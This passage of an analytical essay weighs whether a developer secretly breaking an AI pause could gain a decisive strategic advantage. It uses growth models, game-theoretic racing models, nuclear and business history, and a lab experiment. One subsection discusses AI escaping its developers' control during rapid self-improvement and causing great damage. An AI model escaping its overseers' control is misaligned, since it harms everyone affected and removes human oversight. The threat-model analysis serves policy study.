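Gan's equation gives a rough value for each view. The first row below keeps the tenfold gain in research speed. The second applies the tenfold gain only to labour and assumes that experiments matter as much as labour, so research speeds up by the square root of ten. The third removes the feedback, leaving only the growth in compute.

| Research speed-up from better models, bottom to top of the scale | Full-speed run | Gained in the first three months | Gained in the last three months |
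|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 18 months | 4% of the scale | 51% |
| 3.2 times | 23 months | 4% | 33% |
| None | 30 months | 4% | 19% |

The three views agree about an early defection but differ about a late one. Even without feedback, though, a developer gains almost five times as much in the last three months as in the first three, because it has so many more chips by then.

A developer that cheats in secret might be able to use only a small, hidden part of its compute. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it would cover 11% of the scale in the last three months of the fastest run, instead of 51%. If research speed were strictly proportional to compute, it would cover 3%. Anyone who thinks compute is the tightest constraint should therefore worry less about small secret projects and more about a state or company that can divert a large share of its chips.

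Feedback can also keep a cheater's lead growing after its rival finds out and resumes work. At constant speeds, a cheater lost most of its extra lead within a year of its rival's return. Suppose two developers have equal compute and the one behind closes 10.6% of the gap each month by diffusion, as in Gan's calibration. If one cheats for the first three months of the run and the other then resumes, the rival advances at 1.9% of the scale a month against the cheater's 1.6%, so the gap starts to close. If they pause at month 12 of the run and one cheats for the next three months, the cheater then advances at 9.1% a month against 7.9%, so the gap keeps widening even after the rival has returned to full speed.

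METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training, which suggests that the leading labs were near the bottom of this scale in late 2026, or had not reached it. Three months of cheating would gain least at that point. If a pause began there, the gain would grow while everyone complied, because new chips would keep arriving. After a year's pause at the bottom of the scale, three months at full speed would cover 9% of the scale instead of 4%, and covering all of it would take about 11 months instead of 18.

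## Whether a lead can become decisive

A developer that cheats on a pause late in the run gains much more capability than one that cheats early. To win the contest, though, it must turn that capability into power that its rivals cannot undo. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom thought a project might have time to stop every rival if it built strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, a few months before anyone else.

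World domination is very hard to achieve. Mateusz points out in *Counter considerations on AI arms races* that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the outcomes it wanted. Mateusz also separates the claim that AI could in principle give one state a decisive advantage from the claim that a state could get one soon, under present conditions. Someone can accept the first claim and still doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough.

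### Why a few months might be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*, that being months behind on artificial general intelligence "could mean being permanently left behind". Lawfare noted that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same forecast.

Aschenbrenner expected billions of AI scientists to compress a century of progress in weapons into less than a decade. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. An American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, as could a lead of only months if AI improved itself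 very quickly.

For a lead of months to become decisive, progress would have to accelerate enormously. If progress were ten times as fast as before, so that a century's worth took a decade, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. For a six-month lead to equal 20 years, weapons would have to improve 40 times as fast as before, and for a three-month lead, 80 times. Most estimates of how far followers trailed in late 2026 were between three and nine months. METR's evidence of a doubling in speed at Anthropic concerns AI models, whereas engineers also have to build and test weapons.

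The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that a side with a technological lead can win battles with few losses. It is weak evidence that such a lead would give one nuclear power control over another, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition still left Saddam Hussein in power.

### Gradual progress and hoarded ideas

A decisive lead might not require a sudden leap. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that pace, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as those 30 years. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance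 that a single project would become able to take over the world.

The historical comparison probably exaggerates what a lead can do, because an army sent back 30 years in time would soon run short of the fuel, parts and trade it relied on. But Kokotajlo answered the common objection that one project would have to invent more than everyone else combined. The leading project can use every published idea as well as its own secret ones, so it only needs more secret ideas than any one rival has.

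In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world finds 30 important ideas a year and a decisive lead is 30 years, or 900 ideas. A project three years ahead has 90 secret ideas. If research then speeds up tenfold, the world finds 900 ideas in three years, so a three-year lead becomes decisive. But the project's 90 secret ideas now put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 900 to be three years ahead again. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead while everyone speeds up is almost as hard as extending it to 30 years at the old pace.

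This correction applies less to a developer that secretly breaks a pause. In an ordinary race, the leader's head start gets shorter because most new ideas are public and speed everyone up. During a mutual pause the others have stopped, so the cheater makes most of the new discoveries and shares none of them. The ordinary race returns only when its rivals resume work. Kokotajlo himself still thought that one company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive lead.

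### What a leader needs besides capability

The Modern War Institute at West Point describes three ways superintelligence might favour the first country to build it: a weapon that overwhelms every defence, faster science, and more productive industry. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests asking who could take each route, what materials it needs, how long the leader would have to control the AI, and how others could counter it. The table gives rough answers for four routes.

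| Route | What the leader would do | What it needs besides capable AI | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Disable a rival's weapons and communications | Secrecy and a way into the rival's systems | Systems with no network connection |
| Disarming strike | Destroy a rival's nuclear forces all at once | Sensors, missiles and drones in large numbers, and time to build them | Hidden submarines and mobile launchers |
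| Economic growth | Outproduce rivals with automated factories | Robots, electricity, materials and years of faster growth | Rivals that copy the technology |
| Commercial dominance | Win the customers and buy up the chips | Capital, supply contracts and customers who stay | Better or cheaper products |

Hacking suits a secret defector best, because it needs no new factories that a rival could notice. A disarming strike is much harder to prepare in secret. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could make such a strike practical, but the attacker would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines at the same time. Aschenbrenner imagined sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The leader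 would have to design and mass-produce all of these before its rivals caught up.

The leading state would also have to trust that a first strike would work. Two guests told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target, so near-certainty is very hard to achieve. A strike that was 95% effective against 600 warheads would leave 30, enough to destroy many cities. The guests thought the most plausible route was to attack the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. Arbel and Tokson reply that many of China's nuclear systems have no network connection and would be hard to disrupt this way.

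The economic route takes longer. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI makes the leader's economy grow by 30% a year while the follower's grows by 3%. After ten years the leader's economy is about ten times as large, but after six months it is only 12% larger. If the follower then adopts the same technology and grows as fast, the leader stays 12% ahead. Growth can therefore be decisive only if the follower cannot copy the technology for years.

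Factories and power stations also take time to build. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical view that construction times, regulation and limits on compute would spread the whole transition over decades. China might be better placed than the United States to build quickly, since Aschenbrenner estimated that in a decade it had added generating capacity roughly equal to America's total. The first to build industry in space might be able to shut others out, but Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Our research*, judge that this has only about a 5% chance of giving the first mover a decisive lead, and about an 85% chance of giving it a large but recoverable one.

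Most of these routes are open only to states. Paul Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight the American government, because it might gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism. To do this, the company would need officials who would listen to it and who kept their power.

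### Objections to a decisive lead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who want to race tend to assume that, at some level, the leader can dominate a rival one level below. If progress is continuous, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. But a leader can cover many levels in a short time if AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's calibration, a three-month lag amounted to half the capability scale by the end of the run. Continuous progress therefore makes a decisive lead harder to get, but still possible.

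For a lead to be decisive, better AI must also produce military strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. The best reply is that AI might provide new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions, which would depend less on numbers. Nobody has seen either on the necessary scale, so the historical evidence supports the sceptics, although no earlier technology could do its own research.

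A developer may also be unable to get far enough ahead for its lead to be decisive. If each advance takes more compute and data than the last, pushing the frontier forward is harder than following it, especially when followers can train on the leader's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could break this pattern by improving its own training methods, provided those gains do not run out too soon.

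Theft could also erase a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. They doubt that companies could reach level four or five within months. But AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers, and a thief needs chips and skill to use a stolen model. If Parrack is right that a leading American lab would work faster than a Chinese one at equal capability, a theft would close the gap only briefly, and the Chinese lab would have to steal again to keep up.

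Rivals might also sabotage a project that they expected to dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider any of these objections conclusive. In their table of payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, and racing while the other holds back was originally worth 4. The doubts about a decisive advantage lead them to lower the 4 to 3, so that a country gains nothing by racing alone. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order depends on the size of the cut, and at 3.5 a country would still gain by racing alone.

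### A leader that loses control of its AI

A country or company has a decisive advantage only while it controls the AI that provides it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point against the strongest argument that a short lead could become decisive, which is that AI might improve itself very quickly. Rapid self-improvement would produce the largest leads, but it would also leave the least time to check whether each new system does what its developers want. If a developer has a 40% chance of getting far enough ahead and a 50% chance of keeping control when it does, its chance of holding a decisive advantage is 20%.

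Aschenbrenner answered that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety, and suggested that it might need to delay for six months in the middle of the acceleration. A leader two years ahead could do that and stay ahead. With the leads of late 2026, a six-month delay would use up most or all of the advantage, unless the follower depended heavily on the leader's work.

The risk of losing control is a good reason not to defect, but it gives little reassurance to a developer that has paused, because a rival may underestimate the danger and continue anyway. If the rival's AI then escapes control, the developer that paused suffers too. Mateusz points out that an AI could also do great damage without giving its owner a reliable way to win.

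### Being ahead and finishing first

In Gan's extreme case, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes the frozen leader after 12 months, yet the leader still finishes first. By the same equations, the follower leads by 6% of the capability scale after 24 months and by 21% after 36. A leader at full speed would have covered that 21% in its first ten months. When the leader restarts, new chips have made its research eight times as fast as when the pause began, though its capability is unchanged. It regains the lead in under two months and reaches the top of the scale about eight months before the follower would have reached it alone.

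Whether this defection is decisive depends on what counts as winning. If the winner is whoever first reaches the top of the scale, the follower loses despite three years of cheating. If a temporary lead is enough, for example because the follower can use it to disable the leader's data centres, the follower has almost 26 months to act. Gan's model does not determine which definition is right. When developers start level, any cheating puts one of them ahead at once, so Gan tries a range of thresholds for a decisive lead, from 6 to 18 months of full-speed progress.

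The result also depends on how slow the follower's own research is. In the same equations, a follower whose research runs at 42% of the leader's speed finishes around month 31, before the leader restarts. The leader finishes first only if the follower's research runs at less than about a quarter of the leader's speed. Gan calibrates this ratio at 13%, but Parrack roughly estimated 53% for a Chinese lab. A leader that noticed the cheating and restarted early would do much better, but it cannot count on winning if it waits three years.

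### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city in a single explosion. It still did not dominate the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

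Part of the explanation is that the United States had few bombs at first, mostly with a yield of around 20 kilotons, and needed bombers to carry them deep into Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had also just survived losing a great deal of land and much of its army to Germany. The United States might have won a war by bombing Soviet cities and continuing as it built more weapons, but it chose not to start one. Whether it lacked a decisive advantage or had one and did not use it, a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon of the age did not settle the contest by itself. This offers limited reassurance to a government that fears a more ruthless rival, since that rival might use such an advantage.

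AI differs from the atomic bomb in two ways that have opposite effects on a lead. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. It had to build a nuclear industry before it could use what the spies had learned. Someone who stole an AI model could run it at once on existing chips, so an AI monopoly would probably be easier to break. But an AI model can also help build its successor, which an atomic bomb cannot do, so a lead in AI could grow in a way that the nuclear lead did not. For a six-month lead to cover as much progress as those four years did, progress would have to be about eight times as fast.

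### Pioneers in business

Commercial leads have a much longer record. In their 1988 paper *First-Mover Advantages*, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described three ways in which the first firm in a market can stay ahead:

- It can keep a technological lead, through patents or through experience that lowers its costs.
- It can secure scarce resources before others arrive, such as the best sites or suppliers.
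- It can win customers who later find it costly or inconvenient to switch.

They also described how followers can win by copying the pioneer's research and avoiding its mistakes, while the pioneer may be slow to abandon products and equipment it has already paid for. Book Stacks Unlimited was selling books online by 1992, three years before Amazon, and its owner sold it to Barnes & Noble in 1996. Nintendo overtook Atari in video games, and Palm overtook Apple's Newton in handheld computers.

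The statistical evidence is mixed. Boulding and Moore found that pioneers were unprofitable on average, while Robinson found that surviving pioneers had lasting advantages in market share. The findings are compatible because Robinson's leaves out the pioneers that failed. A company that keeps going through a pause cannot know in advance whether it will survive.

In AI, the technological lead looks like the weakest of the three mechanisms, because so much knowledge reaches competitors. Switching costs also look low. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few network effects, meaning a product does not become much more useful to each customer as more people use it. Customers often choose between models on price and convenience, though switching could become harder if companies build their work around one developer's systems. Control of resources is the most plausible source of a lasting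 lead, since a developer with more revenue can reserve more chips and electricity, which competitors cannot copy.

OpenAI had a large early lead in the market after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Aschenbrenner recalls that it seemed far ahead of Google then, but that Google was a serious competitor again a year and a half later. By 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had more revenue than OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

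The two companies count revenue differently, because Anthropic includes the full value of sales through partners. Axios reported in October that counting OpenAI's sales the same way had raised its annualised revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's quarterly figure to about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

OpenAI's experience is evidence that a commercial lead is hard to keep, but it does not show what a company would lose by stopping, because OpenAI kept developing new models throughout. A company that paused for a year while a competitor sold steadily better models could lose many of its customers and the money to reserve chips for its return, even if the competitor never came close to dominating anyone.

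## When it pays to keep going while others stop

Even a lead that isn't decisive can tempt a developer to break a pause. The developer will weigh what it could gain by continuing against the added risk of disaster, and it will have to guess what its rivals will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, gives exact conditions under which a developer does better by continuing.

### Two rivals and one prize

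Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between pausing and racing without knowing the other's choice. Safe advanced AI is worth 1 in total, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If both pause and finish the work carefully later, the risk of disaster is 5%. If they avoid disaster, they share the value equally, so each can expect 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475.

If only A races, it wins a share w of the prize and B gets the rest, but the risk of disaster becomes q. A can then expect w(1 − q), which is more than 0.475 when

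q < 1 − 0.475/w

If w is 0.9, which is close to a decisive advantage, A gains by defecting unless the risk is above about 47%. If w is 0.6, a risk of about 21% is enough to deter it.

A must also consider that B might race. Under the table's assumptions, a second racer adds ten percentage points to the risk, and two racers share the prize equally. The last column shows how confident A must be that B will pause for pausing to be A's better choice.

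| Winner's share (w) | Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Lone racer expects | Lone pauser expects | Each expects if both race | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Pausing never pays |
| 0.9 | 50% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 27% |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (0.63 against 0.475) or races (0.30 against 0.07). The same is true for B, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Trust doesn't help here, because A would cheat even if certain that B would pause.

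The other rows are assurance games, also called stag hunts after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. When w is 0.9 and a lone racer runs a 50% risk, a developer no longer gains by cheating on a joint pause. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because it yields 0.20 and pausing yields 0.05. Both sides pausing and both sides racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

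Danger alone may not end a mutual race. In that same row, A would do better to drop out only if its own racing raised the risk from 50% to more than 90%. Reducing the winner's share does more to encourage stopping. If the risk is 30% when one developer races and 40% when both do, cutting w from 0.9 to 0.6 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which A does better to stop if it is at least 27% confident that B will stop too.

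Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their view, the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage makes racing attractive but also extremely dangerous, because a race raises the risks of war and of losing control of the AI. In the table's terms, q tends to be high when w is high.

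*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) treats AI development as a type of prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs follow the pattern in the top row of the table. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the risk and the prize. Dasdan also ranks AI above climate change and nuclear weapons on an index of how hard cooperation is, but the index rests on judgement and cannot establish the payoffs.

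### When disaster is worse than losing

The 47% threshold depends on treating a disaster as no worse than total defeat. Most people would rather live under a rival's dominance than die. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives disaster its own value. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it safely gains W, and a disaster costs everyone D. Cheating on a joint pause then pays only if

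q < W/(W + D)

The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

The formula does not include how bad it is to lose to a rival, so fear of losing cannot turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise how confident a side must be that its rival will stop before it is worth stopping too. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side must be at least 44% sure that its rival will stop. If losing is five times as bad, it must be at least 71% sure. A government that dreads its rival's victory may therefore keep racing, even though it would honour a pause if it trusted its rival to do the same.

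### A race in which safety costs speed

Developers can also cut corners on safety to varying degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

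Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up:

leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

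For example, if enmity is 1, the gap is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win with a level just below 0.2. It would do so, because it prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its own safety level to 0.3, so that the runner-up could win only by abandoning safety altogether. This leaves a 70% risk of disaster. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6.

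Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, in which teams know only their own capability or know nobody's. Their formulas give these disaster risks when μ is 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team gains by dropping all precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
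| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At a μ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

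Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team then knows whether cutting corners would change the result. Publishing every team's capability can still be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, publishing lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

A later model supports the finding about the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them, which is the mutual racing of the assurance game on a larger scale.

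### Luck and shared risk

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny edge is worth a great deal of risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, the chance of winning depends on the gap in performance, which is capability minus safety, and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

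chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × performance gap))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With a performance edge of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states choose to be safe. Risk generally rises with m.

Luck also changes the finding about information. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, publishing both states' capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is above that. Publication can lead a weak state to stop taking risks by showing that it has no hope of winning, but it can also show two close rivals that a small sacrifice of safety would decide the race. In a pause, disclosing capabilities is therefore most useful early on, while progress is still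 uncertain. Near the finish, inspectors might do better to confirm that each side has stopped without revealing exactly how far it had got.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly in response. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The case fits the model, but it is a single example chosen for that purpose, and domestic politics also influenced the build-up.

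They also changed the model so that the loser's carelessness adds to the risk, since a state that is behind may run dangerous tests of its own. This raises the overall risk, because a state that slows down takes on the full disadvantage in the race while its caution removes only part of the danger. Weaker states may take more care, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but that effect is smaller. In *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI labs have published results and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 model. They also advise readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

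### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, returned to a choice between pausing and racing, but allowed one state to be ahead. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
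- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh the capability gap. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing brings none. If the rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

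C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

where P is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The frontrunner's rival has a low P, so the frontrunner is willing to pause at a lower cost of catastrophe than the laggard is. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would stop even while its rival raced:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × P − 1

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, these formulas give the following stable outcomes:

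| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When neither state is ahead, trust matters over a wide range of costs. With a gap of 0.2, a lack of trust is no longer the obstacle to a pause. The frontrunner may want to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard has an incentive to race, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

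A joint pause is easier when the prize (W) is smaller or luck (σ) plays a larger role. With two evenly matched states, either cutting W to 0.7 or doubling σ to 0.2 makes a joint pause stable at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ also means that mutual racing stops being stable above a cost of 2.2 instead of 8.9.

This is a good argument against the claim that a moratorium can never be in a state's interest, but weaker evidence that one is in any state's interest now. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, and safety reduced speed correspondingly less, the laggard's threshold at a gap of 0.1 would rise from 2.8 to 4.8. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk and that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will race even if its rival's estimate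 is correct.

Their evidence that governments are becoming more worried consists of expert statements, new safety institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity. This evidence shows growing concern, but it can't establish whether a government's C is 1 or 5. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the same work, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

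### Pausing from behind

In the moratorium model, the lagging state is harder to persuade to stop than the leader. *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* argues, however, that a laggard may gain by stopping first, because if it is going to lose anyway, it is better off losing to a rival that has time to be careful. The leader, no longer under pressure, can then pause too and resume if the laggard does.

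The two arguments differ mainly in timing. Roussel and colleagues have both states choose at once, so the laggard's restraint cannot influence the frontrunner. With the same payoffs, the outcome changes if the laggard moves first. When the gap is 0.1 and C is 2, mutual racing is the only stable outcome of the simultaneous game, and the laggard expects −0.07. If the laggard instead pauses visibly and cannot restart, the frontrunner's best reply is to pause too, and the laggard expects 0.27. But if the laggard could restart in secret, it would expect 0.34, so the frontrunner has good reason to demand proof.

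The 2023 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues also gives some support. When luck plays no part and enmity is 0.5, a laggard that is 0.1 behind expects a payoff of 0.1, and one that is 0.4 behind expects 0.4. The laggard loses in both cases, but it is better off further behind because the leader cuts fewer corners to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1 this benefit disappears, because the laggard gets nothing from a rival's safe victory.

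The post lists four conditions for the laggard, and each is doubtful in practice:

- The laggard cannot win at current speeds. A developer three to nine months behind might still win through luck, theft or a new method.
- The leader will not slow down enough on its own to be overtaken. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slowdown by September 2026, which gives a follower a reason to wait for them to stop first.
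- The laggard would rather lose safely than suffer a disaster. This is probably true of most companies, though a government that regards its rival as a mortal enemy may disagree.
- Coming second brings no reward worth racing for. AI companies earn revenue from models that are not the best, so for them this is usually false.

Even a small chance of winning can outweigh the benefit of stopping. Suppose the risk of disaster is 30% and the laggard has a 5% chance of winning the race, with 90% of the prize going to the winner and the rest to the loser. If the laggard stops, there is a 20% chance that the leader pauses too, which would cut the risk by ten percentage points. The laggard can then expect 9.8% of the prize if it races and 7.2% if it stops. If the winner takes only 60%, the choices are almost equal, at 28.7% for racing and 28.8% for stopping. Stopping therefore makes most sense for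 a laggard that is almost certain to lose and expects to be treated well afterwards.

The leader must also be able to see whether the laggard has resumed, and be confident that the laggard could not overtake it by restarting late or finding a new research method. The post's author has since largely abandoned the argument, because AI progress may be too abrupt for such a sequence of moves and a short pause may do little to make AI safe.

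A laggard may also hold back even if it has no hope of influencing the leader. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. This is a more modest claim, since such a laggard may continue its research and hold back only from deploying the technology.

### How people behave in a laboratory race

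All these models assume that players calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually choose. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

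Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The payoffs offer one explanation. If players must choose one action for the whole game, a maximum risk of 60% creates an assurance game, in which two safe players expect 59 points each and a lone unsafe player expects about 49. But the real players could change their choice from round to round. In a nine-round game against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. That choice carried a setback risk of only 10%, even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, so the maximum risk mattered much less than it appeared to.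 A pause in AI development has the same weakness if a developer can win with a small breach.

Copying was the clearest pattern. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after a rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

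They also ran an evolutionary simulation, in which a population of players gradually adopts the strategies that earn more. When players strongly favored higher-earning strategies, the most successful strategy at a 10% maximum risk was to always play Unsafe. At 60% it was to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start Safe and then copy the rival. In the version that best matched the experiment, the preference for higher earnings was so weak that a player would adopt a strategy earning 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match is therefore weak evidence that people had learned these strategies.

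The experiment provides some evidence about how suspicion spreads between two people in a short game, but it cannot show how a company's board or a government would act when far more is at stake. It also leaves out the shared danger that the argument for a mutual pause depends on, because a setback harmed only the player who had won.

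## How two companies could hold each other to a slower pace

When the idea of a pause came up at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support one if he could be sure that all his rivals would join it. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and models when competitors stop.

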